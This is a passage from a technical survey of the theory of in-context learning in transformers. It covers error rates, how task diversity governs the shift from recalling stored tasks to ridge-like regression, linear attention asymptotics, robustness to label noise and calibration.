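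Kim and colleagues prove a similar improvement for functions that are smoother in some coordinates than in others. If coordinate i has smoothness α_i and S = Σ 1/α_i, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1 + S/2) times as many demonstrations. This factor is 1,000 for eight coordinates of smoothness 2, and falls to about 45 if six of them have smoothness 20 instead.

In other cases, the network has to learn the structure during pretraining. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners* considers functions f(x) = g(Uᵀx), where g varies between tasks but the r directions in U stay the same. A Gaussian kernel that measures distance only along those directions gives a rate of N^(−2α/(2α+r)) for α ≤ 1, again up to logarithms. The network can store U in its weights and ignore differences between inputs in all other directions. For α = 1, five input dimensions and two shared directions, cutting the error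 tenfold takes 100 times as many demonstrations, compared with about 3,200 times as many if the kernel uses all five dimensions.

The same paper trained transformers in this setting, with random polynomials for g. The attention scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with the kernel along the shared directions, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary Gaussian kernel. For linear tasks with two shared directions, Gaussian and linear kernels that used those directions had almost equal correlations with the scores, 0.64 and 0.66. The scores therefore show that the network found the right directions, but in the linear case they do not show which estimator it used.

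A network can also learn the features. Suppose each task combines unknown features of smoothness τ < α, but its coefficients shrink fast enough that m features approximate it with squared error m^(−2α/d). A method that uses only the τ-smoothness of the functions cannot guarantee a better rate than N^(−2τ/(2τ+d)). Kim and colleagues prove that a network that has learned the features reaches N^(−2α/(2α+d)), up to a logarithm. For τ = 1, α = 2, d = 2 and N = 1,000, this reduces the error from about 0.03 to 0.01. But learning the features requires about 10 million pretraining sequences, compared with 10,000 when the features are B-splines. They also prove that with a fixed number of sequences, no method can avoid the slower rate.

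*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* assumes structure in the family of tasks, namely that about ε^(−s) functions are enough to come within ε of every task, where s acts as the dimension of the family. The constructed network stores such a list of functions, multiplies each by the labels to find which ones fit the prompt, and takes a softmax-weighted average of their values at the query. After enough pretraining, its error falls like N^(−1/3) in any dimension, as described earlier.

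The paper compares this with N^(−2α/(2α+d)), which is slower when d > 4α. However, its labels are exact, so copying the nearest label would give N^(−2α/d), and the bound improves on that rate only when d > 6α. Pretraining also requires a lot of data. For s = 2, d = 5 and α = 1, prompts of 100 demonstrations would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms.

An experiment in the same paper shows a larger benefit than the theorem does. It used quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients, but drew the tasks from a hidden two-dimensional subset.

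| Demonstrations | Pretrained on the subset | Pretrained on all quadratics | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

With four demonstrations, the transformer pretrained on the subset was more accurate than ridge regression with 16. Two exact labels would generally be enough to determine the two unknown coefficients, so the transformer's remaining error comes from the network rather than from a lack of information in the prompt.

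None of these transformer results gives error bars for a single prediction. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning and Inference via Measure-Indexed Kernel Ridge Regression* (Shang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives them for a kernel method that also learns across tasks. The method treats a whole prompt and its query as one input and fits a regression over many tasks. The paper proves that the method's error at a given prompt and query is approximately Gaussian with enough data, which gives confidence intervals on new tasks without refitting.

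### When the smoothness is unknown

The constructions above require a known α, which determines the number of features, the bandwidth and the degree of the polynomial. Using the wrong value can make the error much larger. For example, suppose d = 2, N = 1,000,000 and all constants equal 1. For a function with α = 2, the best bandwidth gives an error of order 0.0001, while the bandwidth for α = 1 gives 0.001 because it averages too few labels. For a function with α = 1, the best bandwidth gives 0.001, while the bandwidth for α = 2 gives 0.01 because it includes examples too far from the query.

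A single network can avoid this loss by fitting the prompt with several bandwidths and choosing the one that best predicts held-out demonstrations. Choosing among G candidates adds an error of order (log G)/N, which is much smaller than the minimax rate. *Transformers as Statisticians* builds networks that select between algorithms in this way.

In *Optimal In-Context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove that pretraining can produce such adaptation without an explicit selection step. A sufficiently large transformer, pretrained on enough data from a mixture of tasks with different levels of smoothness, reaches the best rate for each level, even under limited changes in the test distribution. They prove the same for functions that depend on a few hidden directions, where the number of directions may also vary between tasks. Even an estimator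 that knew the distribution of the test tasks could not achieve a faster rate.

A low average loss is not enough for this result, because rough functions account for most of the average loss. Suppose half the tasks in the example have α = 1 and half have α = 2. The best errors are 0.001 and 0.0001 respectively, which average 0.00055. A network with an error of 0.001 on every task has an average error less than twice the best, but its error on the smooth tasks is ten times the best.

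Pretraining must therefore bring the network much closer to the posterior mean. If its Bayes gap over all tasks is ε, its gap on the smooth half is at most 2ε, so ε has to be well below 0.0001. If only one task in a thousand were smooth, the gap on those tasks could be as large as 1,000ε, so ε would have to be well below 0.0000001.

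## How many pretraining tasks are needed?

Most guarantees for pretrained networks so far assume that every pretraining sequence has its own task, so T = K. If the data instead repeat a limited list of tasks, a network can lower its pretraining loss either by storing the list and identifying which task produced the prompt, or by learning a regression method that also works on new tasks.

### Recalling tasks from a list

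Suppose that pretraining uses only the weight vectors w_1, …, w_K, each equally often, and that the noise is Gaussian. Let S_k = Σ_i (y_i − w_k·x_i)² be the squared error of task k on the demonstrations. The labels then have a likelihood proportional to exp(−S_k/(2σ²)) under task k, so the posterior mean is

ŷ = Σ_k p_k·(w_k·x_query), where p_k = exp(−S_k/(2σ²)) / Σ_j exp(−S_j/(2σ²)).

We will call this the recall estimator. On tasks from the list, no predictor has a lower average error.

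The noise level controls how strongly the weights p_k are concentrated on the best-fitting task. If the demonstrations are (1, 1.5) and (2, 1.0) and the tasks on the list have slopes −1, 0.5 and 1, their total squared errors are 15.25, 1 and 1.25.

| σ | Weight of −1 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 1 | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
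| 10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The estimator picks the best-fitting slope in the list when there is little noise, and stays close to the list's plain average, 0.17, when there is a lot.

This method can do badly on a new task. If the true slope is 2, for example, the estimate can never exceed 1, however long the prompt. In d dimensions, the estimate approaches the stored vector nearest to the true one as the prompt grows. The typical squared distance to the nearest of K random vectors falls as K^(−2/d), so halving this error takes 2^(d/2) times as many tasks. That is 16 times as many for d = 8 and 65,536 times for d = 32.

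Ridge regression does not use the list of stored tasks. It is less accurate on those tasks, but if they were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, ridge is the best predictor for new tasks from that distribution.

### An experiment with a limited list

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues tested which of the two methods a transformer learns. They used linear functions of eight inputs, up to 16 demonstrations per prompt, and label noise with variance 0.25. For each number of pretraining tasks K, they drew K weight vectors once from a standard Gaussian. Each pretraining sequence used one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and noise. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million in total.

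With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer was as accurate as the recall estimator on tasks from the list but did poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, its error on new tasks approached that of ridge regression much faster than the recall estimator's error did.

To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per step to 512 and then 1,024. With up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra sequences favoured recall, as one would expect from more practice on the same tasks. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks or more, they moved the predictions closer to ridge, even on tasks from the list. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold. The threshold therefore marks where the effect of further training reverses. For a fixed amount of training, the error changed smoothly with K.

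They considered two simpler explanations, the first being that the network had not trained long enough to memorise a long list. They trained a smaller network, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as many steps, and the threshold did not move. With short lists, the network's predictions first moved closer to those of ridge regression, then back towards recall. This turning point came later for longer lists, at a step roughly proportional to K^0.47 for a list of K tasks. By this rule, lists above the threshold should have produced a turning point within the longer run, but none appeared. A finite run with a decaying learning rate cannot rule out a much later one.

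The other explanation was that the network stores the tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector in the recall estimator with a Gaussian distribution centered on it, and chose the width that gave the best accuracy on new tasks. The transformer was still more accurate than this modified estimator.

The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for d = 8, 16 and 32 inputs, so it grew in proportion to d. Prompt length grew in the same proportion, and the ratio of signal to noise stayed fixed. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Adding layers or width to the smaller network raised its threshold, as one would expect if remembering tasks takes storage space. Widening the larger network did not raise its threshold.

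### Is the network still Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because Bayesian inference with the pretraining list as the prior cannot explain it. Pretraining draws tasks uniformly from the list, and the posterior mean for that prior is the recall estimator. A network that behaves like ridge has a higher pretraining loss than the recall estimator but does better on new tasks.

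One reply is that ridge regression is also a posterior mean, with the Gaussian distribution that the list was drawn from as the prior. Wakayama and Suzuki treat in-context learning as Bayesian in this sense, taking the distribution that generates the tasks as the prior. They cite experiments by Panwar and colleagues (2024) in which transformers pretrained on mixtures of tasks approximate the Bayes predictor for the true task distribution. They also cite Lin and Lee (2024), whose probabilistic model of pretraining covers both retrieving stored tasks and learning new ones. Raventós and colleagues' own results fit this reading. When they drew the list from a Laplace distribution instead, networks above the threshold learned the optimal estimator for Laplace-distributed tasks.

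The dispute is partly about which prior "Bayesian" refers to. But the reply does not explain why training leads to the Gaussian prior when the network has seen only tasks from the list and would get a lower loss by using the list as its prior. Raventós and colleagues suspect an implicit bias in training. They found that networks trained on long lists end up in the same low-loss region of weights as networks trained on unlimited tasks.

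### A new task in every sequence

The question is simpler if no task repeats, because the model has no list of tasks to recall. Wu and colleagues analyse this case for a single linear attention layer with its weights merged into one d-by-d matrix A. Training is one pass of stochastic gradient descent over T sequences, with a decreasing step size. They again measure excess risk relative to the best layer of this kind.

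Starting from A = 0, the bound has two terms. The first is the error that would remain after the same number of steps on unlimited data, and it shrinks exponentially. The second comes from having only T tasks and is of order

(ψ²·tr(Λ) + σ²)·D·log T/T,

where D is an effective number of weights. Each entry of A contributes at most 1 to D, and it contributes much less if it links input directions with little variance. Such entries hardly affect the predictions, so training can leave them near zero at little cost. In the worst case, where all directions matter equally and T is large, D = d² and the bound is of order d²/T up to logarithms.

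The table shows how much the input distribution matters. Its entries use σ² = ψ² = 1, a total input variance of 1 and ten demonstrations per prompt, and omit constants. T′ is T/log T.

| Variances of the input directions | Order of the bound | Tasks for an excess risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| equal in 100 directions | 100²/T′ | 17 million |
| proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | (1 + 0.3·log T′ + 56/T′^(1/4))/√T′ | 8.5 million |
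| halving at each step | (100 + (log T′)²)/T′ | 250,000 |

The results in the last two rows hold for any number of input dimensions, but the guarantee in *Transformers as Statisticians* gets weaker with every added parameter.

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a more flexible network. It computes m features of each demonstration, averages them with equal weights, and passes the average and the query to a second feed-forward network. Noise may be sub-Gaussian. The posterior mean must change smoothly with the prompt, with some exponent α ≤ 1. For the network with the smallest pretraining loss, the Bayes gap is at most of order

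m^(−2α/(d+1)) + m/(N₀·T) + 1/T,

up to logarithms. The first term is the error of approximating the posterior mean with m features. The second contains the product N₀·T because the network makes a prediction at every position in a pretraining prompt, so a longer prompt supplies more training data. The 1/T term remains however long the prompts are, since a longer prompt adds no new tasks.

With the best m, the first two terms are of order (N₀·T)^(−2α/(d+1+2α)). For d = 5 and α = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so reducing these terms tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. This rate is much slower than Wu and colleagues' because the network has to learn an unknown smooth function of the whole prompt instead of one matrix.

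Wakayama and Suzuki varied the number of pretraining prompts for a GPT-2-style model from 500 to 2,000 and the prompt length from 5 to 15. A formula with terms in N₀·T and 1/T explained 91 percent of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas using only the number of prompts or only their length explained 3 percent or less. This supports the claim that the gap depends on both, but it does not test the exponent.

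The theorem allows any distribution of tasks, including a uniform distribution over a fixed list. In that case, the posterior mean is the recall estimator, so the theorem does not settle the dispute about recall.

### Counting tasks and sequences separately

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, let K and T vary independently. They study one linear attention layer and scale the problem so that the function's output has variance 1. The layer has about d² weights, which they fit to T sequences by least squares with a vanishingly small ridge penalty. They then let d grow while keeping three ratios fixed:

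- N₀/d, because a prompt needs on the order of d demonstrations to determine d coefficients,
- K/d, because it takes on the order of d tasks to cover all directions,
- T/d², because there are about d² weights to fit.

In this limit, the derivation gives exact curves for the error instead of upper bounds. Some of its steps are heuristic, but simulations with d = 100 match the curves closely.

The error does not fall steadily as T grows. It rises to a peak at T = d² and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. At the peak, the layer has just enough weights to fit every pretraining answer exactly, including the noise, and this takes very large weights. If the prompts are long and K is much larger than d, the excess risk beyond the peak is

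σ²·d²/(T − d²).

For d = 100 and σ² = 0.01, this is 0.1 at T = 11,000, 0.01 at T = 20,000 and 0.0033 at T = 40,000. For large T it is close to σ²·d²/T, which matches Wu and colleagues' worst case apart from the logarithm. A larger ridge penalty flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues do not expect a peak in language models, which are rarely trained on the same text twice.

The gap between the layer's error on new tasks and its error on tasks from the pretraining list measures how well it handles new tasks. Let K be the number of tasks in the list and d the input dimension. If the labels are exact, the prompts are long and there are many training sequences, the gap is 1 − K/d when K is below d and zero when K is above d. Label noise can increase the gap below d, but the transition stays at K = d.

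The transition comes at K = d because a linear layer cannot store a list. All it can learn about the tasks is how much their coefficients vary in each direction. For standard Gaussian inputs, extending the earlier calculation of the best layer gives a separate shrinkage factor for each direction. If the coefficients have mean square r along a direction and the output variance is v, the layer multiplies its estimate in that direction by

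r / (r + (r + v + σ²)/N₀).

With long prompts, this factor is close to 1 wherever r is positive, and it is 0 wherever r is 0. A list of K < d tasks leaves d − K directions with r = 0. The layer discards a new function's components in those directions, which on average account for a fraction 1 − K/d of the function's variance.

This result gives a different answer to the question about Bayesian behaviour. The layer minimises its pretraining loss exactly and still works on new tasks, so here the architecture alone prevents it from recalling the pretraining tasks. Architecture is unlikely to fully explain the behaviour of Raventós and colleagues' larger network, since widening that network did not raise its threshold.

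### Tasks in a shared subspace

Fewer pretraining tasks are enough if the tasks vary in only a few directions. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025) study weight vectors that all lie in an unknown r-dimensional subspace. The transition then comes at K = r instead of K = d. Letey and colleagues give the same rule for nonlinear functions, in terms of the rank of the task covariance. Takanami and colleagues use the replica method, and their simulations agree closely with the resulting formulas.

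With exact labels, long pretraining prompts and T much larger than d², a layer trained on K ≥ r tasks has an error of r/N on new tasks from the subspace and 1 − r/d + r/N on unrestricted tasks. The table uses d = 100 and test prompts of 400 demonstrations.

| Dimension r of the subspace | Tasks K | New tasks from the subspace | Unrestricted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.925 |
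| 10 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

Learning the subspace reduces the error on similar tasks tenfold, but the layer's predictions then leave out most of an unrestricted task. The five tasks in the last row cover only half of the ten-dimensional subspace. A single softmax layer with 20 inputs showed the same benefit on similar tasks, but without a sharp transition.

Finite prompts help with such tasks. When Takanami and colleagues trained the layer on the exact weight vectors instead of estimates from demonstrations, the error on new tasks did not fall. With exact vectors, the pretraining loss contains no information about directions outside the subspace, so the layer keeps its random starting weights there. Estimates from finite prompts always have small random components in those directions, and the layer learns to suppress them. This acts like a ridge penalty that shrinks as prompts get longer.

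### When more tasks do not help

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extend the theory of Lu and colleagues to test tasks that vary in different directions from the pretraining tasks. Part of the error depends only on the pretraining distribution and the total variance of the test tasks. The rest is a sum over directions. Each term is the variance of the test tasks in that direction times a weight, which is largest where the pretraining tasks vary least. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering of the weights for T > d² and conjecture it for smaller T.

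More pretraining tasks can therefore increase the error on unusual tasks. In one of their examples, d = 120, prompts have 240 demonstrations, and the variances of the pretraining tasks fall evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. The test task lies entirely in the weakest direction. With very few pretraining tasks, the layer predicts close to zero, so its error is about 1. With unlimited tasks and sequences, the error is about 1.14. The shrinkage formula still removes nearly all of the signal, which contributes 0.94. The layer also keeps its estimates in the other directions, which contain only sampling error for this task and contribute the other 0.20.

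Letey and colleagues find that when K is small, concentrating the pretraining tasks more strongly in the main directions can give lower test error than matching the test distribution exactly, because the layer learns a few important directions well instead of many poorly. The advantage fades as K grows, and too much concentration is harmful.

They also tested whether their measure of misalignment predicts the error of a two-layer softmax transformer with 20 inputs. The measure's rank correlation with the error across test distributions was 0.99. Two simpler measures, which also give the most weight to the variance of the test tasks where the pretraining tasks vary least, had correlations of 0.98 and 0.96. Centered kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity, reached only 0.39.

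### Why the numbers differ so much

With eight inputs (d = 8), the transition for linear attention comes at eight tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 16,000 for the transformer. Both numbers grow in proportion to d, but they mark different changes. Linear attention handles new tasks once the pretraining tasks cover every direction. The transformer's threshold is the number of tasks beyond which further training stops moving it towards recalling those tasks, which a linear layer cannot do.

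The experiments also differ in the amount of data per task. Lu and colleagues trained softmax transformers with two attention layers on 10d² sequences, which is 200 per task when d = 20 and K = 20. The gap between old and new tasks nearly vanished when K was slightly below d. Raventós and colleagues trained a larger network, with two million sequences per task when the list had 64 tasks, so it had far more opportunity to memorise.

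Wu and colleagues' bound asks for on the order of d² tasks only because it gives each task a single sequence. For long prompts, with K > d and T > d², Lu and colleagues' formula separates the two counts:

excess risk = σ² · K/(K − d) · d²/(T − d²).

With d = 100 and 40,000 sequences, this is 0.67σ² for 200 tasks, 0.37σ² for 1,000 tasks and 0.33σ² for 40,000 tasks. A linear attention layer needs on the order of d² sequences, but a few hundred tasks, each reused in many sequences, work almost as well as a new task in every sequence.

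## What if the noise level is unknown or the labels are corrupted?

The best ridge penalty is σ²/ψ², so a network that applies the same penalty to every prompt is optimal at only one noise level. Suppose there are 20 input dimensions and 20 demonstrations, and each coefficient has variance 1/20, so the function's output has variance 1. The best penalty is then 0.2 for σ = 0.1 and 5 for σ = 0.5. The table gives approximate excess risks from the same random-matrix formula as before.

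| Penalty | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Ridge regression with the low-noise penalty does worse on noisy prompts than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1. With the high-noise penalty, its error on clean prompts is two and a half times the best possible. A compromise penalty of 1 is not optimal at either noise level.

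### Choosing the penalty from the prompt

A statistician who doesn't know the noise level σ can try several penalties and keep the one that best predicts data left out of the fit. *Transformers as Statisticians* constructs a transformer that does this in a single forward pass.

1. A spare row of the prompt matrix marks each demonstration as training (1) or held out (−1), and the query as neither (0).
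2. Separate groups of attention heads run gradient descent on the training demonstrations, one group for each of G penalties. The groups work side by side, so more penalties need more heads and wider columns but no extra layers.
3. Each column receives the G predictions for its own input.
4. Three more layers compute each candidate's average loss on the held-out demonstrations. They output a weighted average of the candidates whose loss is within a small tolerance γ of the lowest.

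The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let Δ be the largest gap between any candidate's held-out loss and its true risk. A candidate that enters the average has a risk of at most its held-out loss plus Δ. Its held-out loss is at most γ above the lowest, and the lowest is at most Δ above the risk of the best candidate. The squared error is convex, so averaging cannot do worse than the worst candidate in the average. The output's risk is therefore within 2Δ + γ of the best candidate's. (The paper writes Δ in place of 2Δ, but the factor is necessary: one candidate may look worse than it is by Δ, and another better by Δ.)

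When prompts come from a mixture of G noise levels, the best possible predictor is itself a mixture of ridge regressions. Its weights depend on how well each noise level explains the labels. Given the inputs, the labels y are jointly Gaussian with covariance C_g = ψ²·XXᵀ + σ_g²·I, so noise level g gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times

exp(−yᵀ·C_g⁻¹·y/2)/√det(C_g).

For large N and d, the constructed transformer's expected loss (half the squared error) is within order (log G/N)^(1/3) of this predictor's, even though the transformer does not compute these weights. The proof gives the same kind of guarantee at each noise level separately. The bound shrinks slowly as N grows. With four noise levels and constants ignored, it is 0.11 at N = 1,000, and reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many demonstrations.

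*Transformers as Statisticians* also extends the guarantee to pretrained networks, assuming that training finds the smallest pretraining loss. This adds a term of order √(G³d²/(σ_min⁴·T)) to the error bound, where σ_min is the lowest noise level and T is the number of pretraining sequences. For G = 4, d = 20 and σ_min = 0.1, reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 26 billion sequences, again ignoring constants.

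Trained networks do much better than these bounds suggest. In the same paper, a GPT-2-style model was trained on 20-dimensional problems with a mixture of two noise levels, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. At every prompt length up to 40, the model nearly matched ridge regression with the right penalty for each level. After 20 demonstrations, no single penalty did as well on both levels. Models trained on only one level were near-optimal at that level and worse at the other. A second network, which used the attention from the theory and was pretrained on four noise levels, gave similar results.

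The trained model probably does not hold out demonstrations. In the example above, fitting on 15 of the 20 would raise the error of the best ridge regression from 0.10 to about 0.28 at σ = 0.1, and from 0.39 to about 0.50 at σ = 0.5. A model that nearly matches ridge on the full prompt must avoid most of this increase. The exact Bayesian mixture avoids it by using every label both to fit the coefficients and to estimate the noise level.

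A simpler way to select a method is to inspect the labels before fitting anything. A single attention layer with six heads can measure what fraction of the labels are 0 or 1, and later layers can use the result to choose logistic regression for classification or least squares for regression. A GPT-2-style model trained on both kinds of task matched the appropriate method on each.

### Early tests of models trained on clean prompts

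The first experiments on noisy prompts used models pretrained only on exact labels. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how a network predicts when its pretraining data could not teach it to apply a regularization penalty.

Garg and colleagues tested their model for noiseless 20-dimensional functions on demonstrations with added noise of variance 1. Its error followed that of least squares except near 20 demonstrations, though it also peaked there, another case of double descent. The table gives the expected errors of least squares and of ridge with the best penalty, divided by 20 as in their paper. The ridge values are approximate.

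| Demonstrations | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When N is close to d, the inputs nearly always hardly vary in some direction, and least squares divides the noise in that direction by a very small number. A ridge penalty removes the resulting peak in error by keeping the divisor from getting too small, but noiseless pretraining does not push a network to learn such a penalty.

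Garg and colleagues also changed the inputs and the functions. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, with variances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the model matched least squares for the first ten demonstrations, but then its error levelled off. When all inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace, the error fell to 0.0014 after 20 demonstrations. Tripling the coefficients raised the error after 40 demonstrations from 0.0006 to 0.028, far less than the 0.58 from tripling the inputs.

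Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested a network of the same size with six kinds of noise. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, the network's error was close to that of least squares. But they report that near 20, the network kept improving while least squares failed. This disagrees with the earlier result, and it is unclear why.

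Cheng and colleagues estimated the highest noise level σ at which the network still did about as well as without noise. This level was 0.45 for Gaussian noise, 0.39 for exponential, 0.43 for Poisson, 1.10 for uniform, 0.23 for multiplicative and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, which adds one of two fixed values to a few randomly chosen labels. The network did worse than always predicting zero on the last two kinds, and they suggest that it generalises poorly to such unusual distributions.

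Part of the explanation is that σ measures different things for different types of noise. Multiplicative noise changes a label y to y·(1 + ε), where ε has standard deviation σ. The labels in this experiment have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so σ = 0.23 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1, more than twice the Gaussian threshold. Exponential noise with parameter σ has both mean and standard deviation σ, so its root mean square at the threshold is 0.55. For least squares with Gaussian inputs centred on zero, only the mean square of such noise affects the estimated coefficients. The Gaussian and exponential thresholds are fairly close when both are expressed as root mean squares.

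When the test noise exceeded about 0.5, models pretrained with substantial Gaussian noise in the labels were clearly more accurate than those pretrained with little or none. The larger models lost almost no accuracy on clean prompts as a result, but a three-layer model lost more. This agrees with the theory of a single layer, in which a network pretrained on noisy labels learns to shrink its estimates. It also fits the idea that a network needs spare capacity to vary the shrinkage between prompts.

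### Heavy tails, skewed noise and dependent inputs

In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 12-layer model for each of a wider set of conditions and compared each model with least squares, ridge regression and absolute-error regression. Absolute-error regression minimises Σ|y_i − w·x_i|, which gives outliers less weight. The paper's mathematics covers which classical method maximises the likelihood under each kind of noise, and its results about transformers are all experimental.

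The transformer's largest advantage came with Student t noise with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The transformer improved with more demonstrations, while least squares and ridge did not. Absolute-error regression improved only when Cao and colleagues computed it with one of their two algorithms. Both algorithms minimise the same convex function and should give the same result, so the other one's failure to improve probably reflects the computation. In theory, with many demonstrations, absolute-error regression is about as accurate under this noise as least squares would be under noise of variance 2.

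For skewed noise, the baselines could have been stronger if they had included a constant term. The exponential, gamma and Poisson noises are never negative, so they raise the labels on average. A transformer trained on such labels can learn the typical offset and add it to every prediction, which the baselines can't do without a constant term. Under absolute error, the best offset is the median of the noise, which is about 1.7 for gamma, 1 for Poisson, 0.7 for exponential and 0 for Bernoulli noise (which adds 1 to a quarter of the labels). The transformer's advantage was clear for gamma noise and slight for Bernoulli noise, which fits the idea that the offset accounts for much of it.

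The paper also calls absolute-error regression the maximum-likelihood method for exponential noise, but exponential noise cannot be negative, so any w that predicts more than an observed label has zero likelihood. The maximum-likelihood method instead maximizes Σ w·x_i while keeping every w·x_i at or below y_i. Cao and colleagues did not test this method, so their results do not show that the transformer beats the best classical method.

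The experiments on coefficients fit the Bayesian account. With exponentially distributed coefficients, which are always positive, the transformer was more accurate than every baseline up to about 30 demonstrations. The baselines shrink uncertain coefficients towards 0, although the average coefficient in this case is 1. With coefficients spread uniformly over a sphere, the transformer had no advantage.

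Cao and colleagues made the inputs dependent by generating each one as 0.4 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise. The transformer then performed about as well as least squares, and the dependence gave it no clear advantage. The two methods also did not differ when the inputs were skewed but independent.

### Flipped labels

In classification, a corrupted label names the wrong class. *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2025) proves that a linear attention layer can reproduce every wrong label in its prompt and still classify new points almost as well as possible. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

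The labels are +1 or −1, and each input is x = y·μ + z, where z is standard Gaussian. The two classes therefore form clouds around μ and −μ, and the direction of μ is the task. The layer predicts the sign of

(1/N)·Σ y_i·x_iᵀ·A·x_query.

Pretraining uses only correct labels. At test time, each label in the prompt flips with a probability p below 1/2.

To see why both outcomes are possible, let A be the identity matrix, which the trained matrix resembles. Take d = 10,000 and N = 20, with four flipped labels, and write r for the length of μ. If the query repeats an input x from the prompt, that example's own term in the sum is |x|², which is about d + r². If the example's label was flipped, this term favours the wrong label, while the other terms favour the true class by about 13·r² in total. The sum therefore favours the wrong label by about d − 12·r². If the query is a new point, the sum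 has no such term, and it favours the correct class by 12·r² on average, with a standard deviation of √(20d + 164·r²).

| r | Total for a flipped label | Total for a new point, in standard deviations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,892 | 0.24 | repeats wrong labels, misclassifies 40 percent of new points |
| 15 | 7,300 | 5.5 | repeats wrong labels, classifies new points correctly |
| 40 | −9,200 | 28 | corrects wrong labels, classifies new points correctly |

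The theorem requires the class centres in pretraining to lie much farther from the origin than √d. The number of pretraining tasks should be of order d, although about √d can be enough for long prompts with well-separated classes. One demonstration per pretraining prompt is enough. At test time, r may be smaller than in pretraining. If N is a large constant and r = d^β with β between 1/4 and 1/2, the layer repeats all the labels in the prompt with probability approaching 1 as d grows. Its error on new points, whose labels may also be flipped, is at most slightly above p, which is about the error of a classifier given μ.

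The proof relies on gradient descent finding the matrix that separates all the pretraining answers by the widest margin. Frei and Vardi note that such a matrix may not exist if the pretraining labels are noisy, and they leave that case unresolved.

In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) ran experiments with the same layer, but apparently also flipped labels in pretraining. With 20 demonstrations, 1,500 dimensions and 20 percent flips in both the prompt and the query, they found benign overfitting at r = 8.97. The layer reproduced 99 percent of the prompt's labels and reached 80 percent accuracy on new points, the maximum possible with 20 percent of query labels flipped. At r = 1.35 it reproduced only about 75 percent of the prompt's labels, and its accuracy on new points was close to chance. With 30 percent flips, accuracy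 was about 68 percent in 500 dimensions but 63 percent in 1,000, even though r was slightly larger in 1,000. So although the theorem requires d to be large, more dimensions do not always help.

They report that the layer still classified clean queries well at a 40 percent flip rate, but these results need caution. At that rate, more than half the labels are wrong in about 13 percent of prompts with 20 labels, and every method tends to swap the two classes in those prompts. Allowing for ties, accuracy cannot exceed about 81 percent. Higher figures would mean that the validation prompts had fewer wrong labels than the pretraining prompts.

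### Noise and calibration

Frei and Vardi's layer outputs only a class. When labels are random even when the input is known, a useful classifier should also give the right probability. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for labels that equal 1 with probability s(β·w·x), where s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), w is a random unit vector and β sets how informative the labels are. At β = 1, even a classifier that knew w would be wrong about 32 percent of the time.

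A linear attention layer outputs a number R and reports the probability s(R). In the limit of high dimension, with N proportional to d and T proportional to d², the analysis gives

R = c·(β·w·x_query) + Gaussian noise.

The variance of the noise has two parts. One comes from the random inputs and labels in the prompt and falls as 1/N. The other comes from finite pretraining, which leaves the learned matrix uneven across directions, and falls roughly as 1/T in the numerical results. The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations closely match it.

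Noise in R makes the layer overconfident, because an extreme R is partly due to chance. If β = c = 1 and the noise has variance 1, the layer outputs a probability of 88 percent when R = 2, but the label is 1 only about 71 percent of the time. Training counteracts this by making c smaller. If pretraining data are plentiful, a layer trained on short prompts is then underconfident on very long ones, because the smaller c corrects for noise that is no longer there.

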